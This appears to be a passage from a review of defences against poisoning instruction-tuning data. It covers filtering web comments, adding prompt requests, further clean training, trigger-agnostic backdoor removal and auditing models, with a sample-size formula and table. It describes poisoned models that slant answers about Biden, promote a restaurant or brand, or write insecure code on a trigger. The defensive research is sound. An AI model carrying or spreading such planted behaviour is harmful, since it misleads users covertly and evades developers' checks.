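For data from the web, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* proposes several checks but does not test them. Developers could remove user comments before extracting a page's text, or filter the comments separately. They could also flag pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. These checks could also help developers who use web pages as seeds for instruction data.

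Yan and colleagues argue that data poisoning is one of the most serious threats, citing the top ten security risks for language model applications listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Given that threat, it is reasonable for a developer to ask a data vendor about its sources, even if the data shows no sign of poison.

### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to add a sentence to the prompt. Yan and colleagues included a request for accurate, unbiased answers with every question they gave their poisoned models. The request had almost no effect on the slanted answers. It made the marker line appear somewhat less often in code, but it helped much less than filtering the data had.

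The result may partly reflect how poorly a model as small as Alpaca follows such requests. The added sentence worked better on the more capable GPT-3.5-turbo. It lowered the poisoned model's share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the rate for a clean version.

More training doesn't reliably remove planted behaviour either. In the *Thought-Transfer* experiments, further training on clean data barely weakened it. Clean examples on the targeted subject work better if they are in the dataset from the start, as the Biden experiments showed, but the developer has to know which subjects need them. Inoculation prompting has a similar limit, because a developer can't request a behaviour they don't suspect. Sun and colleagues weakened their poison with a method that doesn't require knowing what the poison is, which was to include the instruction in the training loss,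 but the poison still worked in many answers.

Other repairs target backdoors with triggers. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) removed a backdoor that made a model write insecure code. They did so without knowing its trigger, but their method requires the developer to anticipate the harmful behaviour. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes "defensive poisoning", which also works through the training data. AutoPoison's behaviour has no trigger to remove, and few developers would anticipate that a model would suddenly favour one restaurant.

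### Testing the model

Draganov and colleagues found that some poison survived every filter they applied to the training data, and they recommend auditing trained models as well.

How many questions an audit needs depends mostly on whether they bring out the planted behaviour. If a model shows it in a share *r* of its answers, the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

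$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r)}$$

The table applies this formula to three cases from the published experiments. The last assumes that 0.09% of ordinary questions concern Biden, the lowest measurable share Liang and colleagues found for any of their poisoned subjects.

| Model | Test questions | Share of answers with the behaviour | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPoison model, as tested by Li and colleagues | Any ordinary questions | 20% | 14 |
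| Model slanted against Biden | Questions about Biden | 44.5% | 6 |
| Model slanted against Biden | Ordinary questions | 0.04% | About 7,500 |

A short test would expose a model that names a brand by default, but it could easily miss a slant on one subject unless it included questions about that subject. A developer could have a language model write a few questions about each of thousands of companies, politicians and products, then look for unusual answers from the model being tested. For poison confined to one task, the developer could test many tasks in the same way. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) proposes a way to audit instruction-tuned models for such poison.

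A single critical answer about OpenAI doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, because clean Alpaca was sometimes negative about the company too. The developer needs a clean model for comparison, ideally one trained in the same way without the suspect data. The comparison matters even more for refusals, which vary widely between current models for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

A successful test also makes the data much easier to clean. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that developers who knew the planted bias could find the poisoned examples by reading the data or by telling a grader what to flag. Their grader failed when it had to look for every kind of bias. Once someone notices Gibble in a model's answers, searching the training data for that name should find the examples that put it there.
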